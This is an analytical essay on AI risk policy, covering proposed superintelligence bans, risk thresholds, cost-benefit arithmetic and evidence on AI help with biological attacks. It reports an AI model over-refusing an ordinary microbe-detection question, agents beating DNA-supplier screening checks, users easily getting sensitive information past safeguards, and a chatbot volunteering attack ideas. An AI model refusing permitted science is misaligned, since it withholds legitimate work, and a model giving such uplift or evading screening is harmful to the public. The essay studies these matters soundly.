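Hospitals can check this system's answers without understanding how it produced them, by taking biopsies and following up patients whom the system classified as healthy. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations on much the same basis. A wrong diagnosis is terrible for the patient, but it doesn't spread, and the hospital can correct the system before it harms thousands more people. To limit its dependence on the system, the hospital could have doctors read one scan in ten unaided, which would preserve their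 skills and might reveal whether the system was getting worse.

The argument from human checking should rule out a system that people can't follow only if they also can't check its results in time, or if a single mistake could be impossible to undo. An AI system that designs its own successor could meet both conditions. No test can confirm a new model's aims the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, and a model with bad aims could pass them on to the next. Economic policy falls between medical diagnosis and successor design. A government could learn whether an AI adviser was right, but only years later and with many other causes mixed in. Keeping officials who can reject the advice would be better than banning the adviser.

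### A ban that might never end

The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its proposed ban, and they might never be met. Scientists may go on disagreeing about safety, as they do now, and the public may never want superintelligence. If the conditions go unmet because nobody can make superintelligence safe, the ban is working as intended. But humanity would lose everything the technology could have offered if superintelligence would be safe but nobody can prove it.

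MIRI's conditions for lifting the ban are more detailed and may include several years of success in solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which the agreement would forbid, so gathering the evidence needed to lift the ban might require breaking it.

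Supporters can partly answer this. Researchers have plenty to learn from existing models, as Amodei says, and could work on them for years under a ban. Governments could specify in advance which experiments would count as evidence, and let the monitored project go slightly beyond existing models once it had passed those experiments. That would make the condition achievable, but it would bring the policy closer to pacing. Anyone who rejects such steps is proposing a permanent ban and should defend it as one, as Sanders and Casar do.

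### What a ban would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Patients like his father would not survive a ten-year delay.

Supporters of a ban reply that much of the benefit doesn't require superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute argues that AI tools could still help to solve pressing problems, and MIRI's agreement makes exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Nobody knows how much medical progress would continue under these restrictions. A drug-discovery model might fit under the computing limit, but a general system that runs a whole research programme probably would not. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo real benefits, but think the risk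 of extinction outweighs them. If that risk is near 10%, they have a strong case, because the losses from delay, though large, would fall on only some generations, while extinction would take everything from all later ones. Economic models of delay can make the trade-off more precise, but they depend on the same disputed probability.

Scher and colleagues also consider building up society's defences as an alternative. They agree that better defences are worth having, but expect at least one new technology, perhaps a biological weapon, to be cheap to use and too hard to defend against. This is plausible for pathogens but harder to assess for technologies that nobody has invented.

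### Whether anyone could enforce it

A country that stopped alone would achieve little. MIRI estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, so he thinks a failed ban could be worse than no ban.

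Scher and colleagues reply that large training runs are hard to hide because they require thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Intelligence agencies could trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and inspectors could monitor how their owners use them. If a country refused to comply, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. Scher and colleagues do not specify these, but the obvious ones are sabotage and military force, and a ban that led to war between nuclear powers would itself be a catastrophe.

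The plan would also give governments new powers to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they think it would be more dangerous to let perhaps one to ten people control the first superintelligence. That comparison assumes that superintelligence is close and that its owners could control it. If they could not, extinction would be a more serious danger than the loss of liberty, and the argument for the ban would again depend on it.

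The greatest obstacle at present is political. Even Amodei's milder proposal met resistance from both governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times described it as an attempt to curb Chinese AI, as Alberto relates in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres would be a much larger step. MIRI therefore suggests starting with transparency and small measures that build confidence. Waiting also makes an agreement harder to enforce, because chips spread and training becomes more efficient every year. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warned that advances in AI could make it less so.

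## How benefits and harms can be weighed

Deciding on a ban means weighing a disputed probability of extinction against the deaths of patients waiting for better medicine. Regulators of railways, dams and chemical plants have made similar comparisons on a smaller scale for decades, and some of their methods also apply to AI.

### How other fields set limits

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept. He worked out the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared them with the average yearly benefit per person. He found that people accepted more risk from activities with greater benefits. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, his best-known result is that people accept risks about 1,000 times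 higher from activities they choose than from ones that others impose on them.

People's behaviour is an imperfect guide to which risks they find acceptable, since they put up with some only because they don't know about them or have no alternative. When psychologists asked people directly, their answers depended heavily on how much they dreaded a hazard and how unfamiliar it was. An engineered pandemic would be both highly dreaded and very unfamiliar.

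Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sets explicit limits instead. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions:

| Region | One person's yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The activity must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
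| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | The operator may continue but must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more |

"As low as reasonably practicable" means that the operator must add a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This duty matters more than the upper limits on risk, because few industries come near those limits. In 1999/2000, for example, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 for British farm, forestry and fishery workers and 1 in 21,000 for construction workers.

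The HSE combines a limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits because the comparison alone sets no upper bound on risk, while relying only on a limit can force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Public feeling also affects decisions. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government required adventure centres to obtain licences, although the historical risk was low. Companies widely use the HSE's criteria, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise the results in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

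A limit on one person's risk does little to prevent catastrophes, since one explosion that kills 1,000 people adds no more to the average person's risk than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Many regulators therefore set a second limit for accidents that kill many people at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear rule requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times less likely.

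### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which might, for example, require stronger safeguards once a model can break into a simulated company network. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For the same danger, it might forbid a release that raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Testers can check a capability threshold much more easily, but the public cares about the risk of harm.

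Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company can measure risks from biology and computing in the same unit, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. If it sets the limit in advance, it can't wait for a risk estimate and then decide that the estimated level is acceptable. A regulator can also set a limit without prescribing safeguards that will soon be out of date.

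The main drawback is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A company that can release a model only if the estimate is low also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Finally, someone has to decide how much a life is worth. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make that decision implicitly every time they release a risky model.

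They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds:

1. Choose a limit on the probability and size of harm.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which a model without safeguards would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.
4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit.

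At release time, the company then relies mostly on capability tests. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on somebody doing the first step, which the companies' published frameworks mostly leave out.

The scope of a risk limit matters as much as its size. American launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million on all three combined, which is about the same total. Limits set separately for each AI model would have the same weakness as marginal risk, since total risk could grow with every release. Koessler and colleagues also want limits on the absolute increase in harm, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

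### An estimate for computer attacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put figures on the second step. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

*added harm* = (*attempts* × *probability of success* × *harm per success*, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

The results are added up and adjusted by a factor that depends on the form of release. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and 2 for open weights. For trusted access, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for government hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

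They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, which could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. They then estimate the harm that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add:

| Form of release | Added harm a year | Range, depending on the $500 billion starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
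| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use a rough benchmark of $1 billion a year, borrowed from California's law on catastrophic AI risks. To get below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They don't claim that any company's trusted access achieves this.

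They describe their figures as illustrative and list serious weaknesses. They chose the numbers for each kind of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, and they have no source for the release factors. They also count the benefit to defenders as zero. If defensive AI cancelled half the added harm from phishing, scams and other common crime, the total for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, the total would be $18.25 billion. They firmly defend only the result that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm.

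If the model could never complete an attack on a company network by itself, which is its most alarming ability, the estimated total of $67.9 billion would fall by only about a quarter. The remaining $49.9 billion or so comes from the assumption that AI adds 10–20% to the number of common attacks. The total is therefore a poor basis for a threshold on that ability. The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the total, since it requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated network attack at all.

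The total may also be too low because it includes only the extra attacks. Existing criminals would use the model too, and more of their attacks would succeed. For phishing, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed, and each success costs $10,000. They assume AI adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed. The extra attempts alone cause $19.2 billion of harm, but if the higher success rate applies to every attempt, the added harm is $35.2 billion.

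### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but they don't put any numbers into it. In computing, analysts can catch bad estimates by comparing them with recorded incidents. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can check in this way experts' estimates of the number of attempts, their chance of success or the resulting deaths.

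Most existing tests also measure the wrong part of the problem. They cover knowledge and planning, but an attacker must also succeed at every practical stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of managing everything after that, which gives an overall chance of 0.5%. An AI system that made the planning perfect would double the overall chance, but one that raised the chance of managing the later stages to 5% would multiply it by five. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, still leaves room for models to improve, and has been checked by outsiders. They also warn that simply multiplying the chances of each stage can understate the danger, because an attacker who fails by one route may try another.

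For automated AI research, one proposal uses a threshold based on speed instead of calculating expected harm, because such research could lead to harm in more than one way. A company would reach the threshold if its models improved at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. By the proposal's estimate, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the earlier rate.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that finds flaws in hospital software, and criminals could also use it.

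| | Attacks a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 1% | $50 million | $500 million |
| With the model | 1,500 | 1.4% | $50 million | $1,050 million |

The model adds $550 million of harm a year. Of this, $350 million comes from the 500 new attacks, and $200 million from the higher success rate of attacks that criminals would have tried anyway. If trusted access cuts the added harm to a fifth, $110 million remains.

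Hospitals that use the model avoid $1 billion of losses a year. Public release therefore produces a net benefit of $450 million, and trusted access $890 million if every hospital that needs the model gets it. Some small hospitals will probably fail to complete the application, but trusted access is still the better choice as long as it preserves more than $560 million of the $1 billion benefit.

Suppose a regulator wants 60 days to review the model. The hospitals forgo about $164 million of benefit, but the delay also postpones the harm, which is worth $90 million if the alternative was public release or $18 million if it was trusted access. The net cost of the delay is therefore $74 million or $146 million. Waiting costs less the more dangerous the model is. If the review persuades the developer to switch from public release to trusted access, and the hospitals keep the full benefit, the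 cost is recovered in about two months. If the review changes nothing, the cost is not recovered.

### One uncertain probability

So far, the developer could be wrong about most of these figures by a third and trusted access would still be much better than no release. A small chance of a catastrophe changes that. Suppose that, even with trusted access, there is a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that someone uses the model to kill 10 million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year. Comparing them with the benefit requires putting a dollar value on each death. This example uses $5 million. American regulators use more than twice as much, and British regulators use less.

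| Yearly chance of 10 million deaths | Expected deaths a year | Cost at $5 million each | Net result with trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +$890 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $500 million | +$390 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $50 billion | −$49.1 billion |

The benefit justifies release only if the annual chance of a catastrophe is below about 1 in 56,000. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the benefit would have to be about fifty times larger, so there is little point in measuring it more carefully. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, and two careful experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100. Even at 1 in 1,000, ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely, so the developer would learn almost nothing from a decade of safe use.

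A fixed limit doesn't avoid the problem, because existing limits give very different results. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people is 1 in 1,000, the average person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1 in 800,000, which is close to what the HSE calls broadly acceptable. The Dutch nuclear rule, applied far beyond its intended use, would allow a yearly chance of only 1 in 100 quadrillion for an accident that killed as many people. Even a 1-in-100,000 chance would be a trillion times too high under that rule. The HSE itself wouldn't rely on individual risk here, since it accepts that some consequences are too extreme to allow, however unlikely they are.

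The developer can make better decisions about safeguards than about release. Suppose a filter would halve the chance of catastrophe but block $20 million of useful work a year. The filter is worth having if the chance without it is above about 1 in 1.25 million. Two experts who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 may disagree about whether to release the model, but they should both want the filter. This is a good reason to adopt the HSE's duty to keep reducing risk, even if nobody can agree on a limit.

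### Who bears the harm

Expected harm treats a dollar lost by one person as cancelled by a dollar gained by another. In the example, trusted access adds about two successful attacks a year, so thousands of hospitals benefit a little while two suffer a disaster. The hospitals that benefit could compensate the two and still be better off, but they probably won't unless the law requires it.

The victims also didn't agree to the risk. The HSE allows workers ten times as much risk as the public, partly because workers choose their jobs and are paid for them. Someone who counted every dollar of imposed harm as ten would reject the release even if there were no chance of catastrophe, because the $110 million of harm would count as $1.1 billion, more than the $1 billion benefit. Starr's ratio of 1,000 would suggest a higher weight, but he was comparing death rates, and it isn't clear that the ratio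 applies to money. The simplest solution is to set a maximum risk for people who get none of the benefit, and to weigh harms against benefits only when the risk is below that maximum.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why a decision that can't be undone should meet a stricter test. A government that dams a valley can't get the valley back if it later learns that the valley was precious, but a government that waits can still build the dam. The chance to learn more before deciding therefore has value, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves it out.

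Open weights are much like the dam. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model it already hosts. Publication has an 80% chance of bringing a net gain of $300 million a year for ten years, and a 20% chance of causing a net loss of $1 billion a year. The developer can find out which outcome to expect by watching how people use the hosted version for a year.

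| Choice | Expected result over ten years |
|---|---|
| Publish now, permanently | 80% × $3 billion − 20% × $10 billion = $0.4 billion |
| Wait a year, then publish only if it is safe | 80% × $2.7 billion = $2.16 billion |
| Release now in a form the developer can withdraw after a year | 80% × $3 billion − 20% × $1 billion = $2.2 billion |

Publishing immediately passes the ordinary test because the expected result is positive, but waiting is worth over five times as much. Waiting has no advantage when the developer can withdraw the model. This difference supports a stricter test for open weights than for hosted models.

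Delaying deployment is only worthwhile if the developer learns from the delay and would act on what it learned. The HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse not to decide. Waiting is worth much less if another company is about to publish an equivalent model. Delay can also cause irreversible harm if it postpones a cure and patients die before it arrives.

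### How much risk of extinction to accept

Two economic arguments about superintelligence include the benefits to patients, and their conclusions vary widely with their assumptions. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In a simple version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep its gains.

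If another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, people should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year (10% divided by 1%). Jones estimates that a year of life is currently worth about six times annual consumption. That multiple rises towards ten as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them.

Jones finds that how long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years. It would end up about 55 times richer but would run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Reasonable people could hold either view. Jones also finds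 that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because they would be risking their lives for longer lives as well as for more money.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his argument on the longer lives that superintelligence could bring. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die. To those who say that superintelligence would kill everyone, he replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

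A simplified calculation, with numbers that aren't Bostrom's, shows how heavily the conclusion depends on this premise. Someone with 40 years left to live can expect to live longer with superintelligence than without it if success would bring 400 years of life and the chance of immediate death is below 90%. If success would bring only 50 years, the chance of immediate death would have to be below 20%. There is no evidence about how much longer people would live.

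The same kind of arithmetic applies to delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, roughly 0.75%, die each year. Suppose that superintelligence currently has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise save everyone still alive. Waiting a year then saves lives on balance only if it cuts that chance to below about 19.4%. Waiting is clearly right if safety researchers are making rapid progress, but once their progress slows, each further year loses more lives than it saves.

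Bostrom's far more elaborate models account for the pace of safety work, the quality of the extra years, and people who care less about the distant future. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that in many cases the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in his abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces. Such a pause makes most sense if researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system, and it requires a developer who is willing to hold back a finished product.

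The result depends most on who counts. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist. If future generations count too, even a small reduction in risk justifies a long wait. Bostrom says in an opening note that he left future generations out to keep the paper from growing even longer, and that anyone choosing a date would have to consider them. A reply that appears to be his, in a forum discussion of the paper, adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. The paper is therefore better read as showing what follows from one moral view than as advice to hurry.

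If ordinary medicine could add decades to people's lives, they would have more to lose and less reason to gamble on superintelligence. Bostrom's argument also gives no reason to rush the release of a model that finds flaws in hospital software, because that model would not extend anyone's life by centuries.

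## What the evidence shows about dangerous pathogens

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened. Without incidents to study, researchers test the individual steps of an attack. An attacker would need to know what to do, make a workable plan, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and then cause an outbreak. Many tests cover knowledge, several studies cover planning, and one large trial, which used a harmless virus, covers laboratory work. Experts disagree mostly about how hard the later steps are.

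### Knowledge tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, published in 2025. Most of its 322 questions are about troubleshooting, such as identifying the likely cause of a failed experiment. Virologists pick up this sort of knowledge at work and seldom write it down. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

SecureBio gave portions of the test to three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. The experts' low score exaggerates the models' advantage, because a virologist at work can ask a colleague or repeat the experiment. Developers also use different versions of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, covers only the questions without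 images, 107 of the 279 in its version, so its scores aren't comparable with results on the full test.

These tests used to be most helpful when models failed them, because a developer could cite a score below the experts' as evidence that its model was not dangerous (METR, 2026). That argument mostly no longer works. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, with the biological content filters off, and the model beat every expert score on the knowledge tests. The results were less conclusive when the model had to carry out tasks as an agent. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test questions no longer provide any information about new models, though some hard ones still do. Recent models have improved most on those hard questions, which are also thought to matter most for real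 attacks.

A high test score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Experts write the questions and use the right technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Real laboratory data are also messier than test material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, partly because older tests use charts and images that scientists had picked for publication.

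### Planning and computer work

Early studies found that AI gave little help with planning biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study in which 100 participants worked on questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those with only the internet, and the difference could have been due to chance. In an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, teams with and without AI help wrote attack plans, and judges found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

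Newer models help much more with work done entirely on a computer. The review reports that across eight sets of such tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, which is better than the experts but only about half what the latest models score alone. So the novices often failed to get the right answer from a model, or didn't recognise it when they had it. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

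An agent needs less from its user. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three kinds of task: programming a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA for assembly, and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent tested beat the median expert on all three, though agents did worse when a task required new reasoning rather than published methods. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running one model's instructions correctly assembled harmless DNA. Three experiments are very few, but they suggest that machines can do some of the manual work as well.

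Experts also benefit from AI help. In an Anthropic trial of 33 biologists with doctorates or similar training, those with AI help scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise about a catastrophic attack, compared with 0.37 for those without. The judges did not consider any of the plans fully viable. The experts' improvement may matter more than the results for novices, because trained biologists already have many of the practical skills that novices lack. Nobody seems to have run a laboratory trial with experts.

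SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays a New York Times report in which David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, says a chatbot volunteered ideas for an attack that he hadn't thought to ask about. The companies replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Relman's account is good evidence that the model's safeguards failed. It is weaker evidence that the model would help a novice carry out an attack, because a novice would lack Relman's ability to judge which ideas would work.

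### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the models without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

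For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff taught everyone laboratory safety but no techniques, and the people assessing the samples did not know who had used AI. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

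| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Participants with AI also finished growing cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

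The headline result is much less informative than it looks because it depends on nine people. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than that. At the observed success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

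The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned to use. It estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. It also gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for novices using the AI models of mid-2025. The results also surprised forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks.

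Even an accurate measurement of uplift would not be enough to estimate the risk, which also depends on how many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 novices a year attempt to make a dangerous virus and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 raises the expected number of successes from 0.002 a year to 0.0028. If easy access to advice led 200 people to try instead of 20, the expected number would rise tenfold, to 0.02, even if the advice were useless. The trial could not measure whether more people would try, because Active Site recruited and paid the participants.

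### What the trial means for the models of late 2026

The trial may understate the danger in some ways and overstate it in others. The participants had only 39 sessions of four hours each, and many used the models poorly. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. A determined attacker might take a year and learn to use the models better. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. It also removed filters that an attacker using a commercial service would have to get past.

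The larger problem is that the models are old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the developers have replaced those models several times since. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' chat records and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. They looked at a planning step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as getting it right, but the new analysis found that 31 of the 60 went into their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

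If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as actually did. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the planning right may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that both bad advice and poor manual skill held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the older models' answers suffered much more when questions were badly written. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

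Apparently nobody has published such a trial of comparable size. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten participants, too few to show much. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four leading models while it was running. A company usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide, and tightening safeguards if the results are bad. This works only for hosted models, because a developer can't tighten safeguards on open weights that people have already downloaded.

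So the trial is reassuring about the models of 2025 but provides little evidence about Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Their developers can't cite it as evidence of safety. Critics who claim that a novice would now succeed with these models need evidence other than the models' test scores.

### How much protection hands-on skill provides

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people learn by doing. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades, and that the hard part is carrying them out. Students may need more than 50 attempts to learn to measure small amounts of liquid properly. People learn these skills from a mentor and through repeated failure, which a chatbot can't easily replace.

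Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy. They write for SecureBio and, with their co-authors, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work.

The trial partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video can apparently teach some of what a mentor would. But nearly everyone failed to produce the virus. Olvera is probably right about the typical novice in an eight-week attempt, but Jia and colleagues have the better argument about policy, because a barrier that stops 93% of novices in two months may not stop a persistent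 novice in two years, and people can hire or recruit someone with the skills.

Robots might also weaken the barrier. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that coding agents had made computational biology software much easier to use. If commercial laboratories run experiments for anyone who sends instructions, their checks on customers will matter as much as the customers' skill.

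### The developers' ratings

OpenAI first gave a product its "High" rating for biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and do tasks for a user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the rating and the accompanying safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

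Anthropic now uses two levels to classify models' chemical and biological weapons capabilities. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which would increase the number of people able to make one. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could do the work of the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon, which could give a state or a well-funded group a weapon nobody has prepared for.

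In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also places that model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed little from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent Fable models.

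These ratings are judgments about what precautions to take, so a CB-1 rating does not mean that anyone has watched a novice succeed. The negative finding on CB-2 matters more, because it is the reason Anthropic doesn't have to do more, but it is based on little evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the finding depends mostly on exercises with human experts. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons, so one unusually imaginative expert could change the result.

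Anthropic has also updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), so it may not have judged Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 by the same wording. A company can have good reasons to change a definition that turned out to be unclear. But when it says that a decision is becoming less clear, it should report the result under both the old and new definitions for a while.

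### What the precautions cost

Biological safeguards block a lot of ordinary science. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method that helps laboratories find microbes in patient samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist gave the two best open-weight answers, one of which cost five cents, 85% and the Opus 5 answer 75%.

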